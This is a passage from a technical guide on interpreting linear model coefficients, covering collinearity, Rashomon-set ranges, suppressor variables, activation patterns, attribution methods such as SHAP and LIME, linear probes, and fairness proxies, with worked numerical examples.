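One of their tests used the part of the speech-recognition model Whisper that writes out the text, with a classifier that had also learned to recognise "up" inside words like "cup". Adding predictability to the regression changed the coefficient of frequency from −0.09 to +0.05. The two inputs had a correlation of 0.31 and a VIF of 1.10, which no collinearity check would flag.

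The sign could reverse because frequency was very weakly correlated with the score (−0.02, compared with −0.13 for predictability), so even a small overlap could outweigh that relation. Houghton and colleagues conclude that the joint regression hides a real negative effect of frequency, but the evidence is weak because the 95% intervals around both coefficients include zero. The result is a good example of how a sign can flip at a low VIF, though it doesn't show which sign is right.

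### Reporting a range across equally good models

The Rashomon set contains all models of a given type whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's. As *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) points out, a single model's coefficients describe only that model, and researchers have proposed reporting the range or distribution of an input's importance across the set instead.

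For least squares, the range is easy to calculate. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) shows that the set is an ellipsoid centred on the least-squares coefficients, and gives a formula for the smallest and largest value of any weighted sum of them. For a single coefficient with standardised variables, the formula reduces to

least-squares coefficient ± √(tolerance × VIF)

where the tolerance is the loss of R² that the analyst is willing to accept. With a tolerance of 0.02, the examples give these ranges:

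| Quantity | Least-squares value | Range across the set |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.00 | 0.76 to 1.24 |
| Spending | −0.50 | −0.74 to −0.26 |
| This month's weight | 1.25 | 0.24 to 2.25 |
| Last month's weight | −0.75 | −1.76 to 0.25 |
| Sum of the two weight coefficients | 0.49 | 0.35 to 0.63 |

Every household model in the set has a negative coefficient on spending. In the blood pressure model, even the sign of the coefficient on last month's weight is uncertain, but the sum of the two weight coefficients lies in a narrow range. An analyst can therefore safely report that the model predicts blood pressure about 0.49 standard deviations higher for someone whose weight was one standard deviation higher in both months.

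A confidence interval shrinks as the sample grows, but the Rashomon range for a fixed tolerance doesn't. With a million people, the confidence interval for last month's weight would be a narrow band around −0.75. The Rashomon range would still include positive values, because a model with two positive coefficients predicts almost as well. Readers need to know this when they interpret oscillating coefficients, and refitting on resamples won't reveal it.

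Logistic regression has no such formula, so *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) approximates the set with an ellipsoid and samples coefficients from it. For short models that use only a few of many inputs, *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) counts how often each input appears across the good models and reports its lowest and highest importance. In one of its tests, input 599 appeared in place of input 600 with a similar importance, which suggests that the two are nearly interchangeable. Someone who looked at only one model would have missed one of these inputs.

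The weak point of this check is the tolerance, because a larger tolerance always gives wider ranges. The analyst should choose the tolerance before seeing the ranges and set it to a loss of accuracy too small to matter in practice.

### How to run the check

1. Refit the model on several hundred bootstrap samples. For each coefficient, record the spread, how often the sign changes, and how much its rank by size moves.
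2. Calculate the VIFs. A value of 10 makes the standard error about three times as large, which may be harmless in a huge sample and fatal in a small one, so read it together with the spread from step 1.
3. List the inputs that are close to duplicates and compare their signs. Large coefficients of opposite sign suggest oscillation, even if they are the same in every resample.
4. Group the near-duplicates. Keep one of them, average them, or replace them with one input and a difference, as with weight and recent weight gain. If the model has to stay as it is, report the total for the group.
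5. Vary the penalty, if there is one, and keep every model whose accuracy on new cases is within the tolerance. Note which signs and ranks differ among them.
6. Report the range next to each coefficient, and say whether it comes from resampling, from changing the penalty or from the Rashomon set.

For the superconductors, step 4 might mean keeping one average and one measure of spread for each of the eight properties, which would leave 17 inputs instead of 81. The analyst would have to test how much this reduces accuracy. Sharma and colleagues also favor selecting inputs, but leave open which method is best.

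### Is a stable coefficient enough?

Murdoch and colleagues say that nobody should interpret parts of a model that aren't stable under appropriate changes to the data and the model. They apply this rule to short models in particular. If small changes in the data alter which inputs a lasso keeps, its coefficients shouldn't be interpreted.

The rule is right for claims about the data, but too strict for claims about the model. A lender that scores applicants with a formula can truthfully say that each late payment adds 0.5 to the sum, even if last year's data would have produced a coefficient of 0.2. A rejected applicant may still want to know about the 0.2, since her rejection could depend on which year's data the lender used.

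Murdoch and colleagues call stability a prerequisite for trusting an interpretation, but it is not sufficient. A large enough ridge penalty makes coefficients stable by shrinking them all practically to zero. Checking stability also doesn't reveal errors that every resample shares. The asthma term in the pneumonia model would probably have been stable across any number of bootstrap samples from the same hospitals.

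## Check whether a weight marks a signal or cancels noise

A coefficient can be large, correct and the same in every sample even though its input has no relation to the outcome. This happens with a suppressor variable, an input that improves the prediction only by removing noise from another input. Anyone who takes its weight as a sign of a relationship will look for the signal in the wrong input.

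### The smallest case

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example from brain recording. Electrode A picks up a brain signal plus the patient's heartbeat. Electrode B picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting B from A leaves the signal, as these invented readings show:

| Signal | Heartbeat | Electrode A | Electrode B | A − B |
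|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | −3 | −1 | −3 | 2 |
| −1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| −1 | −3 | −4 | −3 | −1 |

The weights are 1 and −1, so a reader who ranks the electrodes by weight size will call them equally important. But B reads 5 or −3 equally often whether the signal is 2 or −1, so nobody could predict the signal from B alone. The model leaves no error, so refitting it on other recordings would give the same weights, and a stability check would reveal no problem. According to Haufe and colleagues, the two non-zero weights show only that at least one electrode picks up the signal.

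The same thing can happen with two readings from one sensor. If a model subtracts brain activity recorded before a flash of light from activity recorded after it, both readings may get large weights, even though the earlier reading can't contain a response to the flash.

### Noise that cancels only in part

Real noise is rarely identical in two places. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a model in which it can differ. Suppose a patient imagines moving the right hand (y = 1) or the left hand (y = −1), equally often. Electrode A records y plus noise, and electrode B records only noise. Both noises follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8.

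1. Given B, the best guess of A's noise is 0.8 × B.
2. Subtracting that guess gives A − 0.8B, which is y plus the noise that B can't predict. The best weights are therefore proportional to (1, −0.8).
3. The remaining noise has a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.6.

The model guesses "right hand" when the sum is above zero. With A alone, it guesses wrong when noise pushes the reading more than one standard deviation the wrong way, but with both electrodes the noise must push the sum more than 1.67 standard deviations.

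| Inputs | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Electrode A | 84% |
| Electrode B | 50% |
| Both | 95% |

B is useless as a predictor on its own, but adding it to the model removes more than two thirds of the errors. The inputs have a VIF of only 1.5, so a collinearity check wouldn't flag them either.

The weight on a suppressor can be larger than the weight on the input that carries the signal. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the best classifier gives B twice the weight of A, although the class has a correlation of 0.83 with A and only 0.04 with B. Its correlation with the weighted sum is 0.92. B gets a large weight partly because its readings vary much less than A's, and standardising both inputs reduces B's weight to 0.43 times A's. With two standardised inputs, a pure suppressor's weight is always smaller than the other weight, because the ratio of the weights equals the correlation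 between the inputs.

That limit doesn't hold with more inputs. Suppose two electrodes each record the signal, the heartbeat and some noise of their own, while a third records only the heartbeat, and every component has a variance of 1. The standardised weights are then 0.58, 0.58 and −0.67, so the electrode that records no signal has the largest weight in absolute value.

### Blood pressure and age

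*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure rises with age in healthy people too, so a model can predict the disease better by correcting for age.

Suppose that a disease is equally common at every age and raises blood pressure by 20, and that healthy people have an average blood pressure of 100 + 0.5 × age. A reading of 135 is 20 above average for a healthy 30-year-old but exactly average for a healthy 70-year-old. A good model therefore uses blood pressure − 0.5 × age. The negative weight on age correctly indicates that, among people with the same blood pressure, older people are less likely to have the disease. A doctor would be wrong to conclude from it that the disease is rarer in old age.

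In practice, a suppressor may also be weakly related to the outcome. If electrode B picked up a tenth of the signal, its best weight would still be −0.76 times A's, although its marginal association with the outcome would now be positive. This is one way a coefficient's sign can reverse.

Authors disagree about which of these inputs to call suppressors. Martin and Haufe (2026) note in *cc-Shapley* that older definitions partly contradict each other. Their own causal definition requires some path between a suppressor and the outcome to run through a collider, which is a variable that two others on the path both affect. In the example above, blood pressure is a collider because age and the disease both raise it. Unlike the narrower definition, theirs includes inputs that are related to the outcome on their own.

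### Forward and backward models

Haufe and colleagues trace the problem to the direction of the model. A backward model starts from the measurements and estimates the signal:

estimated signal = w₁ × A + w₂ × B

A forward model starts from the signal and describes how it shows up in each measurement:

A = a₁ × signal + noise
B = a₂ × signal + noise

The numbers a₁ and a₂ form the activation pattern. An entry of zero means that the signal doesn't reach that electrode. In the imagined-movement example, the pattern is (1, 0) while the weights are (1, −0.8).

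Which one to use depends on the job. A computer that helps a paralysed patient communicate has to estimate the signal accurately, so it needs the weights. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know where the signal comes from. A surgeon who relied on the weights could remove tissue that has nothing to do with the function and miss tissue that does.

Haufe and colleagues show how to turn the weights of a linear model into a pattern. For a model with one output, the pattern is the covariance matrix of the inputs times the weights, divided by the variance of the output. In the example, A has a variance of 2 (1 from the signal and 1 from the noise), B has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8.

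- Entry for A: 2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.8) = 1.36
- Entry for B: 0.8 × 1 + 1 × (−0.8) = 0
- Variance of the output: 1 × 1.36 + (−0.8) × 0 = 1.36

Dividing by 1.36 gives (1, 0), the true pattern. (Wilming and colleagues use the covariance of the noise alone, which changes the entry for A to 0.36 before any rescaling but leaves the entry for B at zero.)

The multiplication gives the covariance of each input with the model's output. B's entry is zero because the model subtracts exactly the noise that B can predict, so its output is uncorrelated with B.

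### When a pattern can be read

For ordinary least squares, the pattern adds no information to the marginal associations. The model's errors are uncorrelated with every input, so each input has the same covariance with the predictions as with the outcome, and an analyst can compute the pattern without fitting the model. In the household model, the coefficients of 1.0 and −0.5 give covariances of 0.6 and 0.3, which are the correlations of income and spending with savings.

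With a penalty, the two can differ. In the electrode example, a ridge penalty of 0.5 changes the ratio of the weights from −0.8 to −0.53, so the model subtracts too little noise. Its output then rises and falls slightly with B, and B's entry in the pattern becomes 17% of A's. This entry correctly describes the model's output, but a reader could easily mistake it for a trace of the signal in B.

Reading a pattern as a map of the signal therefore requires several conditions:

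- The signal adds to each input in a fixed proportion. Covariance can be zero for a U-shaped relationship.
- The model's output follows the signal closely. A poor or heavily penalised model can have a misleading pattern.
- The data are plentiful and resemble the cases that the reader cares about, because the calculation uses their covariance.
- If the model has several outputs that are correlated with each other, the analyst also corrects for those correlations.

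Even then, the pattern shows association, not cause. It can also miss inputs that matter only in combination. Suppose two inputs are each 1 or −1 at random and the outcome is their product. Neither input alone is related to the outcome, but together they determine it. A plain linear model would also miss this, but one with an interaction term would predict the outcome perfectly. Martin and Haufe use a similar example to argue that looking at inputs one at a time isn't enough.

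### Patterns in brain imaging

Researchers still use the method, and the brain-imaging software MNE-Python includes it. In *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, Yadav, Romero and colleagues (2026) recorded magnetic fields from the brains of 28 adults who chose between familiar pictures and new ones with unknown rewards. They trained logistic regressions to tell exploratory choices from safe ones. They then converted the weights into patterns before comparing brain regions because, as they explain, a decoder can give weight to a place with no relevant signal to cancel noise. The conversion was sensible, but their classifiers had a ridge penalty, so some cancelled noise may remain in the patterns.

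Li, Segel and colleagues (2024), in *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results*, show how much the choice between raw weights and patterns can matter. They predicted the ages of 965 adults from 55,278 measures of how strongly pairs of brain regions vary together. The raw weights pointed mainly to networks involved in attention and control, while the patterns pointed to several other connections, such as those between hearing and vision. These connections also stood out in the plain correlations with age.

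That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because patterns and marginal associations are closely related mathematically, and nobody knows which connections truly change with age in these brains. Li and colleagues also compared the networks they found on two scan days, using a score on which 1 means perfect agreement. The raw weights scored 0.81, plain correlations 0.76 and the patterns 0.64. The raw weights were the most repeatable even though they are the least suited to showing which connections change with age, so stability alone is not a good reason to trust a map for that purpose.

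Patterns also need a comparison with chance. When Li and colleagues shuffled the ages, strong weights and strong pattern entries kept appearing in the same groups of connections, because the measures are correlated. The researchers therefore compared each group's results with those from the shuffled ages.

### The statistical association property

A feature attribution method scores each input's importance. Haufe and colleagues (2026) say such a method has the statistical association property if every input it scores as important is statistically associated with the outcome. A method with this property may still give a low score to an input that is associated with the outcome, for example because the model doesn't use it.

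Reading a linear model's weights violates the property, as electrode B shows. Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for other popular methods on the same two-input model and proved that many of them also give B a nonzero score.

| Method | What it measures | Result for electrode B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in the output per unit of the input | Not zero |
| Permutation importance | Loss of accuracy after shuffling the input's values | Not zero |
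| Pixel flipping | Loss of accuracy after removing the input | Not zero |
| Partial dependence plot | Average output at each value of the input, with the other inputs varying freely | Not flat |
| LIME | Weight in a simple model fitted around one case | Not zero |
| SHAP | Average contribution to one prediction over combinations of inputs | Not zero |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients added up on the way from a baseline case | Not zero |
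| Counterfactual explanation | Smallest change to the inputs that alters the decision | Includes B |
| Activation pattern | Covariance of the input with the output | Zero |
| M-plot | Average output among real cases with each value of the input | Flat |
| FIRM | How much the M-plot varies | Zero |

Permutation importance shows why so many methods fail to distinguish a variable that carries a signal from one that cancels noise. Shuffling B's readings breaks their link with A's noise, so the model subtracts the wrong noise and its accuracy falls from 95% to 78%, below the 84% it would get from A alone. The drop measures only how useful B is to this formula.

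The successful methods all use the correlations among the inputs, but using them doesn't guarantee success. Wilming and colleagues found that even a version of SHAP that accounts for these correlations gives B a nonzero score. Another method based on Shapley values, which divides up the variance a model explains, gave B zero when calculated from the full model but not when the analyst refitted the model for each combination of inputs. A single counterexample proves that a method violates the property, but a zero in the table shows only that the method passes on this model.

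*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) tested the methods on 100 synthetic datasets of 64-pixel images. The signal appeared in the upper-left and lower-left corners, and a distracting pattern appeared in the upper-left and upper-right. Logistic regressions classified the clearest images almost perfectly. On those images, activation patterns and FIRM also separated signal pixels from the rest almost perfectly, while LIME and permutation importance had an AUC of only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. Some methods scored the upper-right corner above the lower-left, even though only the lower-left contained signal.

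The benchmark favours patterns by design, since it counts an explanation as correct only if it highlights pixels associated with the outcome. Its results are strong evidence against using the other methods to find such pixels. They don't show how often suppressors cause problems in practice, which the researchers say is hard to estimate and may vary a lot between fields.

### Three recent attempts at a remedy

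*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends activation patterns to nonlinear models with a method called PatternLocal. The method starts with a linear approximation of the model around one case, such as LIME produces. It then measures how each input varies with the approximation's output across similar cases in the training data. An input that only cancels noise should get a score near zero.

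The researchers tested PatternLocal with neural networks on synthetic images of block shapes and on brain scans with artificial lesions, so they knew which pixels mattered. It beat the other explanation methods on the non-linear image tasks, except when the shapes moved and rotated against a background of correlated noise. In that case, simple edge filters, which ignore the model, did as well or better. They tuned every method's settings against the known answers, which a real user wouldn't have. PatternLocal also needs enough training cases close to the one it explains.

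Another idea is to whiten the data, which means removing the correlations before fitting the model. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) combined five whitening transformations with 16 attribution methods on synthetic images. On average, the best three transformations made the explanations almost as good as those for images with uncorrelated noise, but the gains varied greatly between methods and models.

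Clark and colleagues also applied the transformations to the two-input model with the same numbers as above. Only partial regression, which replaces each input with the part that the other doesn't predict, reduced the suppressor's weight to zero. The new version of A is A − 0.8B, which is the original model's whole formula, so the new version of B needs no weight. The model still depends on B, which is now part of the definition of the new A. But partial regression was among the weakest transformations on the images, and its success here doesn't carry over to models with more inputs.

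Martin and Haufe take a causal approach. In their main example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates (g) + 40 × diabetes + noise

where "diabetes" is 1 or 0. Without breakfast, a reading of 125 is what one would expect from a patient with diabetes. After 100 g of carbohydrates, it is what one would expect from a patient without it. Ordinary Shapley values therefore count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, and a careless reader might conclude that it protects people.

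Their alternative, cc-Shapley, measures how informative an input is when we set the other inputs ourselves instead of observing them. If we set the glucose level to 125, the carbohydrates eaten at breakfast would carry no information about diabetes, so they get a score of zero. Martin and Haufe prove that any input also scores zero if it doesn't cause the outcome, result from it or share a cause with it. In 3,000 random linear models, observing a variable that acted mainly as a collider usually changed another input's coefficient a lot, but setting the variable left the coefficient unchanged. On real protein measurements, cc-Shapley kept one protein's slight positive association, which became mixed or negative under ordinary Shapley values.

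To use cc-Shapley, the analyst needs to know which variables cause which, and has to assume that no hidden factor affects several of them. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of inputs. The method fits new models of how the inputs relate to the outcome, so it doesn't explain the formula that a lender or hospital already uses.

### How to run the check

1. Print each input's marginal association with the outcome next to its weight, with a confidence interval. Plot the relationship as well, in case it is curved.
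2. Mark the inputs with a substantial weight and an association close to zero. These are the candidates.
3. Remove each candidate and refit the model. If accuracy on new cases falls, the candidate was contributing something.
4. Find out which input it cleans up. Look for an input that is correlated with the candidate and whose weight changed when the candidate left the model.
5. If the model has a penalty, compare the activation pattern with the marginal associations. A gap between them shows that the model's output differs from the outcome in how it relates to that input.
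6. Describe the suppressor by its job, as in "the model uses age to correct the blood pressure reading".

Step 6 usually requires knowledge of the subject. The numbers can show that the model uses age and blood pressure together, but a doctor also knows that blood pressure rises with age in healthy people.

### Isn't the weight right about the model?

A non-zero weight correctly shows that the model depends on the suppressor, and some people need to know this. If electrode B came loose and always read zero, the model's accuracy would fall from 95% to 84%. If a fault added 2 to every reading from B, accuracy would fall to about 58%. A technician who had seen a score of zero for B might not check it. Wilming and colleagues accept in their benchmark paper that measures of influence can help with debugging, and Haufe and colleagues mention developers who want to find and remove unused inputs.

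But accepting the reply means giving up the claim most readers care about, that B is related to the movement, and keeping only the claim that the formula subtracts 0.8 times B.

Even saying that the output "depends" on B can mislead. In the heartbeat example, a stronger heartbeat raises both electrodes' readings equally, so A − B stays the same. The output changes only if B changes while A doesn't, as happens when the equipment fails.

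The difference matters in audits too. Suppose a hiring test underrates women by 5 points, although women and men do the job equally well. A model that predicts job performance will add the equivalent of 5 test points for women. An auditor who sees the weight on sex and demands its removal would put the test's bias back into the predictions. Haufe and colleagues note that a non-zero weight on a protected attribute may mean that the model uses the attribute as a signal, or that it removes the attribute's influence from another input. An auditor can start to distinguish these two cases by checking whether sex is related to job performance and to the model's output.

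### Linear probes

Researchers who study neural networks face the same choice when they use linear probes, which are linear models fitted to a network's internal activity to test whether that activity contains some piece of information. Suppose a probe detects whether a text is in French, and A and B are now two units in the network with the same statistics as the electrodes. Unit A responds to French, and unit B is equally active for every language but shares some of A's noise.

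Linear discriminant analysis is a standard way to fit such a classifier. As Gjølbye and colleagues write it, the weights are

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activity for the two classes and Σ is the covariance matrix. The difference of class means is (2, 0), and multiplying by the inverse covariance turns it into weights proportional to (1, −0.8). Multiplying the weights by the covariance, as for an activation pattern, leads back to the difference of class means.

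The fitted weights detect French with 95% accuracy, compared with 84% for the difference of means. But the difference of means better describes which units respond to French. It is also a better guide for imitating the effect of French text by adding a vector to the network's activity, because French text doesn't lower unit B on average. The difference of means also includes everything else that differs between the classes, so if the French texts in the sample are longer, units that respond to length will show a difference too.

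Penalties blur the line between the two. Probes often have thousands of inputs and few examples, so researchers commonly add a ridge penalty, which has this effect here:

| Ridge penalty | Weight on B, relative to A |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.80 |
| 1 | −0.40 |
| 10 | −0.07 |

As in the household model, a larger penalty moves the weights towards the marginal associations, here the difference of means. Two researchers with the same data could therefore disagree about whether unit B matters just because they chose different penalties.

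A probe's weight on unit B shows that the probe subtracts B's activity. It isn't evidence about how the network works, because the researcher fitted the probe and the network may never do that subtraction. To find out whether the network uses B, the researcher has to change B's activity and see what happens to the network's output.

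## Decide what the coefficients explain faithfully

A faithful explanation is true of its stated target. The usual argument for offering coefficients as an explanation doesn't state one:

1. Anyone can read a linear model's formula.
2. The formula is exactly what the model computes.
3. Reading the formula therefore gives a faithful explanation.

The conclusion follows if the coefficients are meant to explain the model's computation. The household model has a coefficient of −0.5 on spending, and it subtracts 0.5 for every unit of spending. But a reader who uses the coefficient to describe the data may conclude that households that spend more have lower savings. In that survey they have higher savings, with a correlation of 0.3. A reader who applies the coefficient to the world may tell a family how much it would save by spending less, which requires causal assumptions that the formula doesn't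 contain. The argument seems to prove more than it does because "explanation" can refer to an explanation of the model's computation, the data or the world.

### What the formula guarantees

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) writes that interpretable models provide their own explanations, "faithful to what the model actually computes". She applies this claim only to how a model works, which she distinguishes from how the world works. Within that limit she is right, and such explanations have a practical benefit. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score that U.S. courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS doesn't take into account how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. If they had a readable formula, they could see that the input is missing.

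Murdoch and colleagues also say that simple models have high descriptive accuracy. They go further for models with only a few non-zero coefficients, saying that if those coefficients are stable, the analyst can interpret the corresponding inputs as "meaningfully related to the outcome". Suppressor variables are a counterexample, because their weights can also be large and stable. The claim holds only if "related" means related once the other inputs are known.

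Haufe and colleagues object in their 2026 paper that linear models and other "glassbox" models share the limits of post-hoc methods, which try to explain a model after training. The standard interpretation of the weights assumes that the inputs are statistically independent. If they are independent, a model with weights of 1 and −0.8 combines two separate pieces of information about the outcome. If the inputs share noise, as the two electrodes did, the same formula may use one input only to remove noise from the other. A reader needs to know about the data to tell these cases apart. Haufe and colleagues do accept that simple models can make some interpretations easier, for example by leaving fewer inputs to investigate.

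This objection doesn't refute Rudin, because it concerns the data and she was writing about the model's computation. Linear models still have an advantage in that respect, because the printed formula can't misdescribe the computation the way a post-hoc explanation of a neural network can.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton asks that any claim about interpretability fix a specific definition. A lender can do this by saying "these coefficients are the complete formula for your score", which anyone with the formula and a few scores can check. The 2026 benchmark by Billa and colleagues describes linear models as ones in which "the magnitude and sign directly indicate contribution", but doesn't specify whether this means contribution to the prediction or to the outcome.

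The coefficients alone don't fully explain even the prediction, because an input's contribution also depends on the values being compared. The coefficient on age in the Mifflin–St Jeor equation is −5 kcal per day for each year, so the equation predicts 50 kcal per day more for a 60-year-old than for a 70-year-old of the same sex, height and weight. The size of a coefficient also changes with the unit of its input.

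### A zero coefficient doesn't mean no influence

Suppose a bank leaves spending out of the household model and predicts savings as 0.6 × income. Spending now has a coefficient of zero. But income and spending have a correlation of 0.8, so when spending is one unit higher, income is 0.8 higher on average and the prediction is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 higher.

Leaving spending out of the model even strengthened the relation between spending and the predictions. In the full model, predictions rise by only 0.3 per unit of spending, as actual savings do. The shorter model subtracts nothing for high spending, so it overestimates the savings of big spenders.

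Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, clear up such cases by defining what it would mean for an input to be irrelevant:

- Functional: changing the input never changes the model's output.
- Marginal: the input and the outcome are statistically independent.
- Conditional: the input adds no information about the outcome once we know the other inputs.
- Risk-based: the best model of a given type predicts equally well without the input.
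- Causal: setting the input to a different value would not change the outcome.

In the bank's shorter model, spending is irrelevant only in the functional sense. It has a correlation of 0.3 with savings, its coefficient is −0.5 when the model includes it, and including it raises R² from 0.36 to 0.45. Whether it has a causal effect depends on facts outside the model. Its coefficient in the shorter model is zero because the bank left spending out, so the zero is not evidence about how households save.

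### Protected attributes and their proxies

Suppose the excluded input is a protected attribute, such as ethnicity, with two equally large groups coded −1 and 1. With the same correlations as before, a lender can truthfully report a coefficient of zero on ethnicity even though the average predictions for the two groups differ by 2 × 0.48 = 0.96.

Demographic parity, a common fairness criterion, requires predictions to be statistically independent of the protected attribute. In linear regression, a weaker version requires equal average predictions for the groups. In this example, a model that uses income can meet it only by giving group a non-zero coefficient. The best such model is

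prediction = income − 0.8 × group

The subtraction cancels the average difference in income. The model explains 36% of the variance in the outcome, the same as the model with income alone.

A regulator who demands that ethnicity have "no influence" must therefore choose between two incompatible requirements. One prohibits the model from using ethnicity, while the other may require the model to use it. Raskutti and colleagues point out that different fairness criteria correspond to different definitions of irrelevance.

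Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, note that enforcing demographic parity without considering possible justifications may itself count as intentional discrimination under U.S. law. They look instead for proxies, parts of the model that stand in for the protected attribute. A part can include any fraction of each term, from none to all of it. Two numbers describe the part:

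- Association is the squared correlation between the part and the protected attribute.
- Influence is the variance of the part divided by the variance of the whole prediction.

A part is a proxy if both numbers exceed thresholds the auditor has chosen. Suppose a model adds three uncorrelated, standardised inputs, each with a coefficient of 1. The protected attribute has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the first two inputs and 0 with the third.

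| Part of the model | Association | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| First input | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Second input | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Third input | 0 | 0.33 |
| First two inputs together | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Whole model | 0.48 | 1 |

With thresholds of 0.5 for both numbers, the first two inputs together are a proxy. An auditor who tested only individual inputs or only the whole model would miss it. Reading each coefficient separately doesn't help here, because neither input is a proxy on its own.

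Yeom and colleagues developed an algorithm that searches all such combinations. It can also exempt an input whose use is justified, for example by business necessity. They tested it on two policing datasets. In one, exempting a single input left only a much weaker proxy, which suggests this input accounted for most of the problem. The method needs data on the protected attribute and flags any association with it, whatever the cause.

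### Two ways to divide a prediction

Readers often want to know how much each input contributed to one prediction. For a household with average income (0) and spending one standard deviation above average (1), the full model predicts savings of −0.5, compared with an average of 0.

Shapley values divide this difference among the inputs by averaging each input's effect on the prediction over the orders in which we could learn the inputs. This requires a prediction for a household when we know only some of its inputs. Two methods are common. The marginal version fills in the unknown inputs with values from the whole population, and the conditional version uses values from households that match on the inputs we know.

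| What we know | Marginal prediction | Conditional prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Income is 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spending is 1 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Both | −0.5 | −0.5 |

In the marginal version, learning about spending lowers the prediction by 0.5 in either order, and learning about income changes nothing. The Shapley values are 0 for income and −0.5 for spending.

In the conditional version, the order matters:

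1. If we learn the income first, the prediction stays at 0. Learning the spending then lowers it by 0.5.
2. If we learn the spending first, the prediction rises to 0.3, because big spenders tend to have high incomes. Learning that this household's income is only average then lowers it by 0.8.
3. Income's average contribution is (0 − 0.8) / 2 = −0.4, and spending's is (−0.5 + 0.3) / 2 = −0.1.

Both versions add up to −0.5. The −0.4 for income makes sense as a measure of new information, since an average income is lower than expected for a household that spends so much. It would be wrong as a description of the calculation, because the income term is 1.0 × 0 = 0.

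### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have argued for years over which version is right. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defended the marginal version as the right way to drop an input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, report that other researchers argued against using it in risk management because it evaluates the model on combinations of inputs that never occur, such as a licensed driver under 16.

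That objection has less force for linear models. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the marginal value is the coefficient times the difference between the input's value and its average. Impossible combinations are a bigger problem for nonlinear models, which can behave erratically where they had no training data.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between the marginal and conditional versions depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants an explanation that is true to the model, so she should get the marginal version. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response wants one that is true to the data, and may prefer the conditional version. They tested both cases.

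For the loans, they fitted a logistic regression to data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value, then set the top inputs to their averages one after another. Ranking by marginal Shapley value lowered the predicted log odds of default much faster. This was almost guaranteed, because in a logistic regression, setting an input to its average changes the log odds by exactly its marginal Shapley value. The result confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that real applicants could make those changes.

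The researchers took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and fitted a lasso. The conditional version found more of the 40 genes because it gave credit to dropped genes that were correlated with the ones the lasso kept.

An elastic net, which itself spreads weight across correlated genes, did about as well with marginal values. Fitting it took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours. A scientist with a linear model may therefore do better to change the penalty than the explanation. *Feature Importance* (2023) also warns that an input's Shapley value can be large even if the outcome has no functional relationship with it. Spreading credit could therefore rank a gene highly just because it varies along with an active one.

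Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, rejects the compromise and calls the conditional version fundamentally unsound. He argues that it averages two contradictory causal accounts. In the household example, if income drives spending, income gets 0 and spending gets −0.5. If spending drives income, income gets −0.8 and spending gets 0.3. The conditional values, −0.4 for income and −0.1 for spending, are halfway between these, so they match neither account.

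That is a good reason not to read conditional values as causal effects. But they correctly show how each piece of information changes the expected prediction, a question that doesn't require a causal explanation. They can also reveal a dependence that the coefficients don't show. In the bank's shorter model, the conditional values divide our household's prediction of 0 into −0.24 for income and +0.24 for spending, even though spending isn't in the formula.

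Chen and colleagues found the same thing with health survey data on 25,535 people. Their linear model predicted death within five years without using body mass index, but the conditional version still gave body mass index credit. They suggest using this to detect hidden dependence on a sensitive attribute, though they note that a simple correlation analysis can also detect it.

However, calling conditional values "true to the data" is an overstatement, because they describe the model's predictions, which can differ from the outcomes. When we learn only that spending is 1, the full model's expected prediction is 0.3, which matches the data, but the shorter model's is 0.48.

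The disagreement continues. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional values, says the marginal version is known to mislead when inputs are highly dependent. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used implementation for tree models, use the marginal version by default. Sarpong and Commey recommend that anyone who publishes Shapley values state which version they used, since readers can't tell from the numbers.

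### Linear models that explain other models

Sometimes the linear model is an explanation of a more complex model, such as a neural network. Step 2 of the argument then fails, because the formula only approximates what the other model computes. Rudin points out that such a surrogate can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it would equal the original and nobody would need the original.

LIME is a popular way to build a surrogate for one prediction. It creates many slightly altered versions of the case, runs the complex model on them, gives more weight to the versions closest to the case, and fits a linear model to the results. The coefficients describe how the complex model behaves near that case, but they don't show how well the linear model fits or how far it can be trusted.

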